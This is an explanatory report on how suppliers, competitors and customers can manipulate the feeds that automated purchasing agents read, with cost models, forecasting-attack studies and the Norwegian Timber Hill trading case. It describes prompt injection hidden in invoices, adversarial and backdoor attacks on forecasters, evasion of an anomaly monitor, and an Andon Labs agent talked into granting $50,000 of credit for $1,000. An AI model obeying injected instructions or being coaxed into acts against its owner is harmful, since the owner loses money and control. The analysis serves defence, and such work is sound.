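# How suppliers, competitors and customers can manipulate the data that automated purchasing agents act on

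## What purchasing agents read, and who can change it

A purchasing agent is software that chooses what to buy, from whom, how much or at what price, and can commit its owner's money without a person approving each order. Supermarkets have for decades used simple versions that reorder milk and toothpaste when the stock count runs low. Newer agents run on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text to read and write language and can call tools such as a payment service. These agents can search the web for a product, ask a supplier for a discount, and fill in the checkout form.

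Automated purchasing agents act on feeds without inspecting the goods. Feeds are regular sources of data such as prices, stock levels, reviews, forecasts and incoming documents, and other companies and people write much of what they contain. Some of these writers are counterparties, meaning suppliers, competitors or customers whose interests differ from those of the agent's owner, and they benefit when the agent buys badly. A supplier would like a larger order at a higher price, a competitor may be glad to see the owner stuck with unsold stock, and a customer may want a discount that the owner never meant to give. A human buyer deals with the same people, but can also visit the warehouse, call a colleague, or wait a day if a price looks odd.

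### One order, from data to payment

Take a café chain whose software orders paper cups. Each night the tills send in the day's sales, the storeroom sends its count, and suppliers send prices and delivery times. The chain uses about 400 cups a day, its usual supplier delivers in five days, and the owner wants a reserve of 600 cups in case of a busy week. A standard rule in stock control then gives the reorder point, the stock level at which the software places an order:

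daily use × delivery time in days + reserve = 400 × 5 + 600 = 2,600 cups

When the count falls to 2,600, the software works out how many cups to buy, say 12,000 for 30 days' use. It compares the offers by unit price, delivery fee and each seller's record of late deliveries, and picks one. Then it sends a purchase order, which commits the chain to pay. When the cups arrive, it records what came, when, and at what price, and uses those records in next month's estimates.

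Suppliers and customers provide several of the numbers in that calculation, so they can change what the software orders even when its arithmetic is correct. If the supplier quotes a delivery time of ten days when it could deliver in five, the reorder point rises to 4,600 cups and the order goes out five days sooner, although the chain needs no more cups than before. Daily use comes from customers' orders. If someone places large online orders and then cancels them, the software may still count them as sales, raising recorded daily use to 500 cups. Under the same rule, it would then order 15,000 cups.

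Recording manipulated data can prolong the damage. A forecasting model that learns from last month's inflated sales figure orders too much again, even after the person who inflated it has stopped. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the records a model learns from, so that its later decisions are wrong.

An agent built on a language model goes through the same steps, with less separation between them. One model reads the offers, reviews and supplier's emails as text, weighs them, and calls the payment tool. A supplier can change a number the reorder program reads, but not the rule it applies. The language model, however, receives its owner's instructions and the supplier's text in the same form.

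### Which agents are buying in late 2026

Replenishment software is the oldest kind of purchasing agent and has some of the widest authority. A planner sets the approved suppliers and maximum quantities in advance, the software orders within those limits, and people review mainly the exceptions. Supplier-negotiation software works similarly. The owner sets a range of acceptable prices and payment terms, and a chatbot negotiates and closes deals within it. Walmart has used a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate with some of its suppliers. Online merchants use automatic repricing software to set their selling prices. The merchant chooses a minimum and a maximum, and the software moves the price between them as rivals' prices change. Although this software buys nothing, it commits its owner to trade at a price calculated from competitors' data, so competitors can manipulate it in much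 the same way.

Among tools for ordinary shoppers, Amazon's Auto Buy comes closest to the full definition. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* reports that the shopper sets a target price or discount and ticks a box once, the software buys the item if the price reaches the target, and the shopper has 24 hours to cancel before it ships. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* adds that the software checks prices every 30 minutes and charges the default card. According to EcomCrew, a site for online sellers, a request stays active for up to six months and buys one unit, and only Amazon Prime members can make one. A user post on the bargain forum Slickdeals gives a limit of 200 active requests. These rules cap the number of units but not the total spending, so 200 requests for $50 items would commit $10,000.

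Auto Buy began as a feature of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, a figure that includes people who only asked a question. Alexa for Shopping replaced Rufus in May 2026 and kept Auto Buy, but it handles repeat purchases more cautiously. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, reports that Alexa puts recurring items such as dog food in the cart for the shopper to review.

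The personal agents that Meta and OpenAI launched in 2026 can use much more of the web but have less freedom to pay. Meta's Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after its user closes the app, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Ingham reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026) that it had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by November 9. Users must approve each purchase separately, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). The payments company Stripe handles many of these checkouts through its wallet, Link, which asks the user to approve the total. If a business does not accept Link, the wallet issues a single-use virtual card limited to that purchase.

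OpenAI's Dots follow a similar pattern. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, 2026). OpenAI is at first limiting the payment feature to US subscribers on the Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The agents themselves have spread faster, and OpenAI extended them to its Plus plan worldwide on December 2 (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026). Because Dots come with paid plans, they have at most that many users, and probably far fewer.

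Muse and Dots fall just short of the definition of a purchasing agent because a person approves every payment. They are still worth treating as purchasing agents because the approval comes after the agent has read the pages, compared the sellers and dropped most of the options. The user sees the chosen item and its total, but not a better offer that the agent rejected because of a misleading page. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives also worry about people who approve requests by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorized them.

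The approvals may not last either. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. The card network Visa and OpenAI had already announced a similar plan in June, with spending caps and restrictions on which merchants an agent may pay, and they raised the possibility of paying business invoices the same way, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Walmart planned a feature for November that lets customers set an agent's spending limit, according to Cross's *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (2026).

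Companies can already give an agent its own payment card, with authority ranging from a single transaction to a recurring budget. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay under the card's limit and still buy something it had no authority to buy. The limit therefore doesn't stop a seller from getting the agent to buy the wrong item, as long as the price is below it.

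Andon Labs, a company that lets language models run small businesses and publishes what goes wrong, has given its agents the broadest authority on public record. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in company offices, and its agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, according to its *Safety Report* (2025). People still reviewed some of the agents' actions and stopped at least one ill-judged email. In 2026 the founders gave an agent named Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna signed a lease, haggled with suppliers and hired staff, according to *World's first AI store manager*, published on the broadcaster Kim Komando's site. In Stockholm another agent, Mona, took over a café, including its supplier contracts and stock purchasing.

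None of Mona's known purchasing errors in its first two weeks required anyone to deceive it. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It sent ten orders to one supplier of disposables in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees, and it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). An owner who is used to errors like these will have trouble spotting an error that a supplier caused on purpose.

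### Who writes each feed

Most of the feeds these agents depend on have at least one author with something to gain. The table gives the usual ones.

| Feed | Who writes it | What that party gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Sellers; rivals whose prices the agent tracks; traders who report deals to a price publisher | A seller wins the order with a low headline price and recovers the money in fees. A rival pulls the agent's own price up or down. A trader shifts the reference price in a contract. |
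| Stock | Suppliers, distributors, marketplace sellers | A supplier who reports a shortage gets earlier and larger orders. A seller who claims stock it lacks keeps buyers from going elsewhere. |
| Demand | Customers, through orders, clicks and cancellations; anyone posing as a customer | A rival leaves the owner with too much stock or too little. A customer gets a markdown when the surplus goes on sale. |
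| Forecast | Customers who share their buying plans; suppliers; forecasting firms | A customer who overstates its plans has capacity waiting and pays nothing for what it leaves unused. |
| Review | Buyers, paid reviewers, sellers under other names | A seller wins sales that the product would not earn, or takes them from a rival. |
| Document | Suppliers, shippers and certifiers; impostors | The sender collects money for goods it never delivered, redirects a payment, or passes off uncertified goods. |
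| Message | Suppliers' salespeople, customers, other companies' agents | The sender obtains a discount, a concession or an order outside the owner's policy. |

A single party often controls several of the inputs an agent reads. A marketplace seller sets the price, stock figure and product description, and may influence the reviews. Sometimes the entire shop is fake. An agent that checks one of these inputs against another is then comparing information from the same seller.

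Messages deserve more attention than their position at the bottom of the table suggests, because anyone who can write to the agent can send one without access to anybody's systems. In one episode from Andon Labs, a vending-machine agent was selling $50 of store credit for $1. A customer offered $1,000 and asked it to "do the math correctly", and the agent granted him $50,000 in credit. The model was Claude 4 Sonnet, from 2025, and newer models may be harder to persuade.

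Sellers also decide what an agent can read. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, according to Constantin. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes retailers deciding whether and how agents can access their sites. Retailers have ordinary commercial reasons for this, but an agent that cannot access the cheapest shop will report the best offer from the others, and its user may never learn that the comparison left a shop out.

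### Four ways to change what an agent reads

The simplest way for the cup supplier to manipulate the café's software is to state a false fact, such as reporting 200 cartons left when the warehouse holds 5,000, so that the software orders right away. Anyone who counts the cartons can show that the report is wrong.

A counterparty can also take a real action only to change a signal. For example, a rival café could order 2,000 cartons, wait for the supplier's pricing software to raise the price for everyone else, and then cancel. The supplier accurately recorded a real order, so a search for false data would find nothing. Only a pattern, such as repeated cancellations, might reveal the café's intent. In financial markets, this is called spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to give a false picture of supply or demand.

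The supplier can change how it presents its offer while the cups, the price and the delivery time stay the same. It can rewrite its product description in warmer language, add a badge it is entitled to use, or pay for a place at the top of the list. These changes don't affect a reorder program that reads only numbers. A language model also reads the words, which can tip its choice between two similar offers.

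Finally, the supplier can use prompt injection, which means placing text in the data so that the language model reading it treats it as an instruction. An invoice might include an instruction to approve payment or to prefer this seller, in type too small or too pale for a person to notice. Older software would either reject the file or store the line without acting on it.

Real schemes mix these methods. A review from someone who never bought the product is a false fact. If the seller has a friend buy one so that the review carries a "verified purchase" label, the purchase is real, but its only purpose is to move the rating. The methods are worth distinguishing because they call for different defences. A provenance check, which tests who produced a piece of data and whether anyone changed it on the way, will expose an impostor's invoice but not a genuine supplier's lie about its own stock,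 because the lie did come from the supplier.

### When an attack pays

A counterparty with an eye to profit will compare what it stands to gain with what it risks. Let *g* be its gain on each unit, *n* the number of units whose purchase the attack changes, *c* the cost of the attack, *p* the chance of getting caught and *F* the penalty. The attack pays when

*g* × *n* > *c* + *p* × *F*

Suppose the cup supplier can earn an extra $2 a carton by misreporting its stock. The café chain buys 12 cartons a month, or 144 a year, so the supplier would gain $288 a year. Setting up the false report costs $1,500 in staff time. The supplier also estimates a 5 percent chance of getting caught and losing $20,000 in fines and business, which adds an expected cost of $1,000. With a total expected cost of $2,500 and a gain of $288, a sensible supplier would not misreport its stock.

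If 100 such chains run the same ordering software on the same stock feed, one false entry reaches all of them. *n* rises to 14,400 cartons and the gain to $28,800, while the cost of writing the entry stays the same. Nine chains would be enough to break even. With all 100, the attack still earns $2,880 against costs of $2,500 if it changes only one order in ten.

The example assumes a fixed penalty, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. With a flat $20,000 penalty, the supplier profits even if it is certain to get caught, because its $28,800 gain exceeds the $21,500 combined cost of the attack and the penalty. If the penalty grows with the number of victims, reaching more chains helps much less. At a 5 percent chance of getting caught, a penalty above $5,760 per chain makes the attack a loss however many chains it reaches. For some attacks, the penalty is close to zero. Rewording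 an honest product page is not normally an offence, so the seller needs to recover only the cost of the rewording.

Automation raises *n* because copies of one program react alike, whereas human buyers vary in how suspicious they are. Standing instructions also raise it. They stay active until triggered, for up to six months with Auto Buy, and then execute within half an hour, before most shoppers would have looked at the price. Auto Buy's limit of one unit per request protects each shopper from a large loss, but it doesn't limit the seller's *n*, which is the number of shoppers with a request on that item. Automation can also lower *c*, because a seller can often run the same agent on its own test pages and adjust them until the agent picks its product.

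Spreading the loss also keeps *p* low. Each café chain in the example loses at most a few hundred dollars a year, which is less than an investigation would cost, and the loss looks to each chain like an ordinary price rise.

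## False stock, demand and forecast figures

A supplier who exaggerates future demand can sell a buyer noticeably more stock while reducing the buyer's profit only slightly. This follows from the standard rule for how much to order when demand is uncertain.

### What an inflated forecast costs the buyer

Suppose the café chain sells boxed cakes at weekends. A box costs $4 and sells for $10, and on Monday a discounter buys the leftovers for $2 each. The chain must order before it knows the weekend's demand, which averages 100 boxes with a standard deviation of 20, so it falls between 80 and 120 on about two weekends in three.

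If it orders one box too many, it loses $2. If it orders one too few, it misses a profit of $6. Adding another box makes sense as long as the chance of selling it, times $6, exceeds the chance of getting stuck with it, times $2. The two amounts balance at the quantity *Q* for which

probability that demand is *Q* or less = (*p* − *c*) / (*p* − *s*)

where *p* is the selling price, *c* the unit cost and *s* the salvage value, the price an unsold unit still fetches. Textbooks call this the newsvendor problem, because a newspaper seller faces the same choice every morning. For the cakes, the ratio is (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75, so the chain should order enough to meet demand on three weekends in four. If demand follows a normal distribution, that point lies 0.674 standard deviations above the average:

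*Q* = 100 + 0.674 × 20 ≈ 113 boxes

The expected profit is then about $549 a weekend.

Suppose the supplier provides the forecast and inflates the average by 15 percent, to 115. The same rule then gives an order of about 128 boxes. With real demand unchanged, the buyer's expected profit is about $537. The supplier sells 15 more boxes for a total of $60, while the buyer's expected profit falls by less than $12, or about 2 percent.

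The loss is this small because the buyer recovers most of what it spends on the extra boxes. On average, 2.3 of the 15 sell at full price and bring in $23, and the discounter pays $25 for the rest. The loss per box grows from almost nothing on the 114th to about $1.40 on the 128th. A forecast inflated by 30 percent would cost the chain $37, over three times as much, so a supplier who wants to keep the customer has a reason to exaggerate moderately.

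Profit also varies widely without any manipulation. With an order of 128 boxes, weekend profit has a standard deviation of about $149. The chain would need around 650 weekends of records, more than twelve years, to distinguish a $12 drop from chance by the usual test of two standard errors. The cakes also sell out on 8 percent of weekends instead of 25 percent, so the shelves look better stocked than before. Leftovers are a better clue because they rise from about 16 boxes to 29. Comparing the forecast with later sales would expose the bias in roughly two months.

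A competitor would want the chain to order too little. A forecast 15 percent too low cuts the order to 98 boxes and the profit to about $533, and the chain misses about six more sales each weekend. A shop that sells out also does not see the demand it failed to meet, which *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) describes as a central difficulty in ordering from past data. Here, recorded sales would average 91 boxes, although customers wanted 100. Software that treats sales as demand would start its next forecast from 91.

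### Faking the sales record

*Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) shows how an attacker with access to a supermarket's sales records can make it underestimate weekend demand without setting off an alarm. The supermarket forecasts demand with a Bayesian model, which revises its estimates after each day's sales, and chooses its stock by the newsvendor rule. Based on 70 days of genuine records, the best stock for the coming Friday to Sunday was 136 units. The attacker could rewrite the last three weeks of records and wanted the supermarket to buy at least 20 percent less. However, the target used in the experiment was 116 units, a reduction of 20 units, or about 15 percent.

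After each day, a monitor divided the probability of the recorded sales under the model by their probability under an alternative model. It multiplied these ratios over the run of recent days that gave the lowest product, and would raise an alarm if that product fell below a threshold. A run of slightly odd days or a single very odd day could therefore trigger the alarm.

When Naveiro searched for the smallest change to the records that would reduce the order to 116, the altered records set off the monitor. A search for the records least likely to set it off found some that led to the same order without an alarm. In those records, sales fell gradually over three weekends. The model treated the decline as a trend and lowered its predictions, so each new false figure was close to the one it had just predicted.

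The attacker in this experiment knew the model, the supermarket's costs and all of its data, and could write to its sales records. An employee might have that much access, but a rival supermarket normally would not.

Outsiders can add fake demand more easily than they can delete sales. In Naveiro's other example, a company had to decide whether to spend 100 on an advertisement on a web page. Each visitor who saw it was worth 0.95, so buying made sense only if the company expected more than about 105 visitors. Its forecast was around 80. Fake visits during the last 20 time steps pushed the forecast above 105 without alerting the monitor, and buying became the company's best decision. Anyone can visit a web page, but choosing the number of visits this carefully still required full knowledge of the model.

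### Small changes to a forecaster's inputs

Forecasters built on neural networks allow subtler attacks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. To find one, the attacker works out how the forecast error *L* responds to each input *x*, then moves every input by a small amount *ε* in the direction that makes the error larger:

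*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

Repeating this in smaller steps usually gives a stronger attack. Calculating the slope requires the model's internal parameters, but an attacker who lacks them can estimate it by getting two forecasts from the model, one with the input slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) distorted forecasts of Swiss electricity demand by altering only the temperature feed, which forecasters mostly get from outside services. They changed temperatures by at most 4°F, and the average error of three neural networks rose from under 2 percent to between 9 and 13 percent. In a simulated power system that relied on the falsified forecasts, generators fell short of demand on about three days in ten.

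The attack did not use the forecaster's parameters. One version queried the forecaster, and another trained a substitute model and attacked that. The substitute was trained on the same data as the real forecaster, which favors the attacker, and Chen and colleagues note that less data or different data could weaken the attack.

*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on models that forecast probabilities for a range of outcomes. Others had already used models of this type to forecast business sales. In a test on American share prices, changing one price in a 241-day history by 1.6 percent, or 100 prices by 0.16 percent each, was enough to cause trading losses. The attack required full access to the model and a false price history, which a trader could check against any other copy of the public prices.

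### Bad forecasts and bad purchases

Studies like these mostly measure forecast error, but a buyer loses money only if the error changes what it buys. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, measured both. They studied factories that make metals and chemicals with electric current and can shift some production to the hours when power is cheap. Software uses the previous day's prices and published forecasts of electricity demand, wind and solar output to forecast the next day's hourly prices, then plans production around those prices.

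Kortmann and Cramer compared two attacks on those inputs. An untargeted attack pushes the price forecast as far as possible from its original values. Their "mirror" attack pushes it towards a price curve flipped around the day's average, so that expensive hours look cheap. The mirror attack cost the factories far more, even though the untargeted attack caused two to three times as much forecast error.

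The factory's plan depends on which hours are cheapest. If an attack lowers the forecast price for every hour by €20, the same hours are still cheapest, so the factory runs at the same times. It might expect a smaller bill than it gets, but the correct forecast would not have reduced that bill. An attack that changes which hours appear cheapest, however, makes the factory buy at the wrong time.

The attack's strength, or rate, is the largest change it may make to any input, where a rate of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. Kortmann and Cramer inspected the altered curves and judged that a person could overlook changes up to a rate of 0.1. They did not test detection software, which might catch smaller changes. The table shows the mirror attack's results for November 2024, using German market prices.

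| Factory | Saving from flexible production | Extra cost at rate 0.1 | Extra cost at rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At the rate that a person might overlook, every factory kept more than 90 percent of its saving, and almost all of it under the untargeted attack. The mirror attack cancelled most of the saving only at rates that produce visible jumps in the data. At those rates, the aluminium plant would have done better to run at a constant level. Attacks also did less damage in summer, when solar power makes midday electricity so cheap that the price pattern was hard for the mirror attack to reverse.

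These results are partly reassuring for buyers, because the attacker had every advantage, including the forecasting model's parameters. Still, €40,900 a month is a serious loss for one plant, even if it is only about half a percent of its electricity bill. Kortmann and Cramer also call the mirror attack rather simple, and suspect that one designed around the plant's constraints would cost it more.

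### Newer forecasting models

Many companies no longer need to train a forecasting model, because they can apply a time-series foundation model, already trained on data from many fields, to their own sales history. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of these models, using datasets that included one of sales figures.

On the sales data, an attacker with full access increased the error of one model, TimesFM, by a factor of about 46, but increased the error of another, TimeMoE, by only 8 percent. An attacker who could only query the models increased their error by between 23 percent and 400 percent. These figures are averages over settings in which the attacker altered at least a quarter of the 128 past values, and sometimes all of them, so they reflect fairly heavy tampering. The most recent values had the greatest influence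 on the forecast. This helps a customer or supplier, because their new orders and reports are added at the recent end of the record.

Smaller changes to the data do less damage to forecasts. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) limited the changes to 2 percent of the data's average value and could only query the models. On electricity-transformer data, the tampering raised the average error of a forecaster based on GPT-4 from 0.202 to 0.232, while random noise of the same size raised it to 0.213. The error of TimeGPT, a model built for forecasting, rose only from 0.192 to 0.198. Both models are now old.

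Some published attacks also could not be carried out on a real sales record. Replenishment software makes a new forecast every night and uses Tuesday's sales figure in many of them. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that earlier methods optimise each forecast's inputs separately. Such an attack may set Tuesday's sales to 90 for one forecast and 110 for the next, but the database holds only one figure for that day. Su and colleagues designed attacks that use a single false value for each date, and these still distorted the forecasts of four recent models.

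An attacker can also distort forecasts by changing the data only occasionally. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) altered household electricity data as it arrived, at fewer than 10 percent of time steps. Forecast error at those steps increased by up to 2.42 times. Like most of these methods, theirs required access to the model's parameters.

Buyers who choose a forecasting model for its accuracy may get one whose accuracy drops sharply when the data is faulty. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on data with realistic faults, such as sensor failures that spread to other readings. They placed each fault in the part of the historical data that most affected the forecast. The foundation models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile on faulty data, and the model with the second-lowest error on clean data was the least accurate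 on faulty data. The researchers did not design the faults to cause a particular mistake, so the ranking might be different under a deliberate attack.

In data poisoning, an attacker can add training examples in which a short, unusual pattern comes before a chosen outcome. The trained model forecasts normally until that pattern appears in its inputs, then predicts the chosen outcome. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) assumes that the attacker has the whole training set but doesn't know which model the victim will build from it. *BadTime* (2025) assumes that the victim sends its data to an outside training platform that the attacker controls. For ordering software, the trigger could be a run of small orders in particular quantities. Any customer can place such orders, but getting the poisoned examples into the training data is much harder.

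### Who has the access these attacks need

An attacker needs some knowledge of the model and a way to change its input data. The knowledge used to be the harder of the two to get, but free foundation models have made it easier. Zhang and colleagues used the developers' released versions without retraining them. If a buyer does the same, its supplier can download an identical copy and practise attacks on it.

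Permission to change the data is still hard to get, as the table shows.

| What the attacker changes | Knowledge the study assumes | Who could realistically do it |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of sales records (Naveiro) | The model, the buyer's costs and all its data | An employee, or an intruder in the buyer's systems |
| A temperature feed (Chen and colleagues) | Similar past data, or the ability to query the model | The weather service, or someone who intercepts its data |
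| Demand, wind and solar forecasts (Kortmann and Cramer) | The model's parameters | An intruder who has also copied the model |
| Recent values in a sales history (Zhang and colleagues) | A copy of the model, or the ability to query it | An intruder; to a lesser extent, a large customer |
| Training data (*BadTime*) | The training process, which the attacker runs | A dishonest forecasting contractor |

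A customer controls only its own orders, so one that accounts for 10 percent of a seller's sales has to change its orders by 20 percent to move the total by 2 percent. Doing this with real purchases costs money, and the seller would see the change on that customer's account. Manipulating the total is much easier if the customer can cancel orders for free.

### Phantom orders, inflated forecasts and held carts

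Companies misled one another's ordering systems long before attacks on neural networks began. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang explained in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) how a manufacturer that sees only its customers' orders gets a distorted picture of demand. Orders tend to vary more than sales, and the variation grows with each step up the supply chain. This is called the bullwhip effect. One of the four causes they analysed is a "rationing game" that buyers play when supply is short.

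Suppose a cup supplier has 8,000 cartons and ten customers who need 1,000 each. It divides the stock in proportion to orders, so if every customer orders what it needs, each gets 800. If one orders 1,250 instead, it gets about 976 and the other nine get about 780 each. The others can work this out too, and if all ten order 1,250, each gets 800 again, but the supplier now has orders for 12,500 cartons when its customers need only 10,000.

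If the supplier's own purchasing software treats all orders as demand, it will count the 2,500 phantom cartons and buy materials for 25 percent more cups than its customers can use. Once the shortage ends, the customers cancel the extra orders, and the supplier is left with the surplus. The customers can cause this without breaking into anything or knowing how the supplier's software works, as long as they can cancel for free and have a reason to expect rationing.

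*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* measured this behaviour in a grocery supply chain with a single supplier and 73 stores, using transactions for 3,251 products over 1,370 days. When stock ran low upstream, the stores rushed to build up private reserves. By the study's estimates, this stockpiling increased its measures of the bullwhip effect by between 6 and 19 percent, so most of the extra variability came from other causes.

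These stores were reacting to real scarcity, but a supplier could try to provoke the same rush with a false stock report. Most of the damage would then come from the supplier's customers reacting to each other. Each would see its rivals ordering early and have good reason to do the same, even if it doubted the report.

Customers can mislead a supplier more quietly by inflating the forecasts they share with it. In the cake example, suppose the margins stay the same, but the bakery now holds the finished boxes at its own risk and the café chain supplies the forecast. If the chain inflates the forecast by 15 percent, the bakery prepares 128 boxes instead of 113. The chain's risk of a shortage falls from 25 percent to 8 percent, and the bakery bears the $12 a weekend that this costs.

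The bakery may eventually notice that the chain never takes as much as it predicted, and scale down the chain's forecasts. The chain then has a reason to inflate them further, and a new customer with an honest forecast may get too little stock because the bakery scales down everyone's figures. Contracts can give customers a reason to forecast honestly, for example by charging them for capacity they reserved and did not use.

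Attackers can use a version of the phantom order on some online shops without placing an order. These shops reserve an item for a few minutes when a shopper adds it to a cart, so that nobody else can buy it during checkout. A bot can add the whole stock to carts, let the reservations lapse and start again. If a shop has 50 coffee machines and holds each for 15 minutes, the bot must reserve each machine 96 times to keep them all off sale for a day. That takes 50 × 96 = 4,800 cart additions, which a program can easily make, and the attacker never pays for a machine.

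A shopper's purchasing agent that checks the shop during that day will find the machine out of stock and may buy from a rival. The shop's own ordering software may also make mistakes. It will order too many machines if it treats cart additions as a sign of demand, or too few if it counts only completed sales, because almost nobody bought one that day. A rival who doesn't know which measure the software uses can't be sure whether the shop will order too many or too few, but gains the day's sales in either case.

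Shops can make this attack harder by reserving stock only at payment or by limiting reservations per customer, though a bot with many accounts can get around that limit. The attacker needs only the access that any customer has, because a shop has to let strangers fill a cart if it wants to sell to them.

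## Market manipulation cases in which machines were the target

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, got a share-trading program to raise its prices against its owner's interest with no more access than an ordinary customer. They traded from home through online brokers, did not know each other, and found the same weakness separately. Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) cleared them in *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), which describes their method in detail but does not name them. Their names appear in Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*.

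### The Timber Hill case

The program belonged to Timber Hill, a market-making unit of the American company Interactive Brokers. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share all day, asks slightly more than it pays, and earns the difference. It has good reason to raise both prices after someone buys, because the buyer may know something that makes the share worth more. Timber Hill's program raised them automatically but ignored the size of the purchase, so someone who bought ten shares could move its prices as easily as someone who bought thousands.

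The traders worked in three phases. In the invented example below, the program initially offers to buy at 99.80 kroner and sell at 100.20, and each trade moves both prices by 0.20.

| Phase | What the trader does | Price per share | Program then buys at / sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys 5,000 shares | 100.20 | 100.00 / 100.40 |
| 2 | Buys 10 shares, five times | 100.40, rising to 101.20 | 101.00 / 101.40 |
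| 3 | Sells 5,000 shares | 101.00 | 100.80 / 101.20 |
| 3 | Sells the remaining 50 | 100.80 | 100.60 / 101.00 |

The trader pays 506,040 kroner in all and gets back 510,040, a profit of 4,000 before brokerage fees. The 50 shares from the small purchases cost 5,040 kroner and sell for the same amount. The trader buys them only to raise the price at which Timber Hill's program will buy back the other 5,000. In the third phase, the program is a purchasing agent, and it pays a price that the seller has just pushed up.

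The program was vulnerable because it ignored the size of trades. If it had moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded, a purchase of ten shares would have shifted them by 0.0004 kroner. The trader would then have bought shares at 100.20 kroner and sold them back at about 100.00, losing roughly 1,000 kroner.

Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 episodes, which brought him 243,000 kroner before fees, and Larsen with 30, which brought him 156,442. Each man averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner an episode. They also ran the scheme in reverse, selling a large block, pushing the price down with small sales and then buying back. They occasionally lost money. They needed shares that few others traded, and they usually finished within minutes, because an outsider's order could break the sequence. The Oslo exchange's surveillance software raised several alarms, and on 14 March 2008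 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares, the shipping company Odfjell, because its price was swinging widely.

The Oslo district court convicted both men in 2010. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90, and confiscated part of their gains. An appeal court acquitted them the next year, and the prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled on 2 May 2012.

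Norwegian law bans trades that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that hold a price at an artificial level. All five judges agreed that the conduct fitted both descriptions. The trades were real and carried a risk of loss, but Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, distinguished them from ordinary speculation because speculators try to profit from price swings, while these two traders made their small purchases to create one. She also considered the price artificial because it came from the program's automatic response and not from normal supply and demand. The price's short duration did not help the defence, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011, in a case about a price that lasted one second, that an artificial price need not last for any particular time.

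Webster still voted to acquit. Read literally, the ban would also cover things that investors do every day. Someone who wants 100,000 shares may place small orders to avoid driving up the price, which misleads others about demand. Norwegian criminal law allows an unwritten exception for conduct that fits the words of a ban but that the legislature did not mean to punish. To decide whether the exception applied, Webster looked mainly at how people in the market regarded the conduct and at the harm it did or could have done.

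The traders clearly intended to move the price and had no respectable purpose, which counted against them. In their favour, the court's two experts and several market participants thought the method was generally accepted. The traders had also acted openly and given no false information. They were small investors who mostly bought only part of the shares on offer at each price, so the experts believed that other investors would not have concluded that the price was too low. Timber Hill had stopped adjusting its prices after every trade, which removed an inefficiency from the market.

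Webster's last argument applies to purchasing software as much as to share trading. A company may sensibly choose a simple program that sometimes loses money to clever counterparties, because a better one would cost more than the losses. She was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a pattern the company had programmed. Larsen took a similar view, telling the Financial Times that "any rational investor could have done what we did," in an article that AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* reprints.

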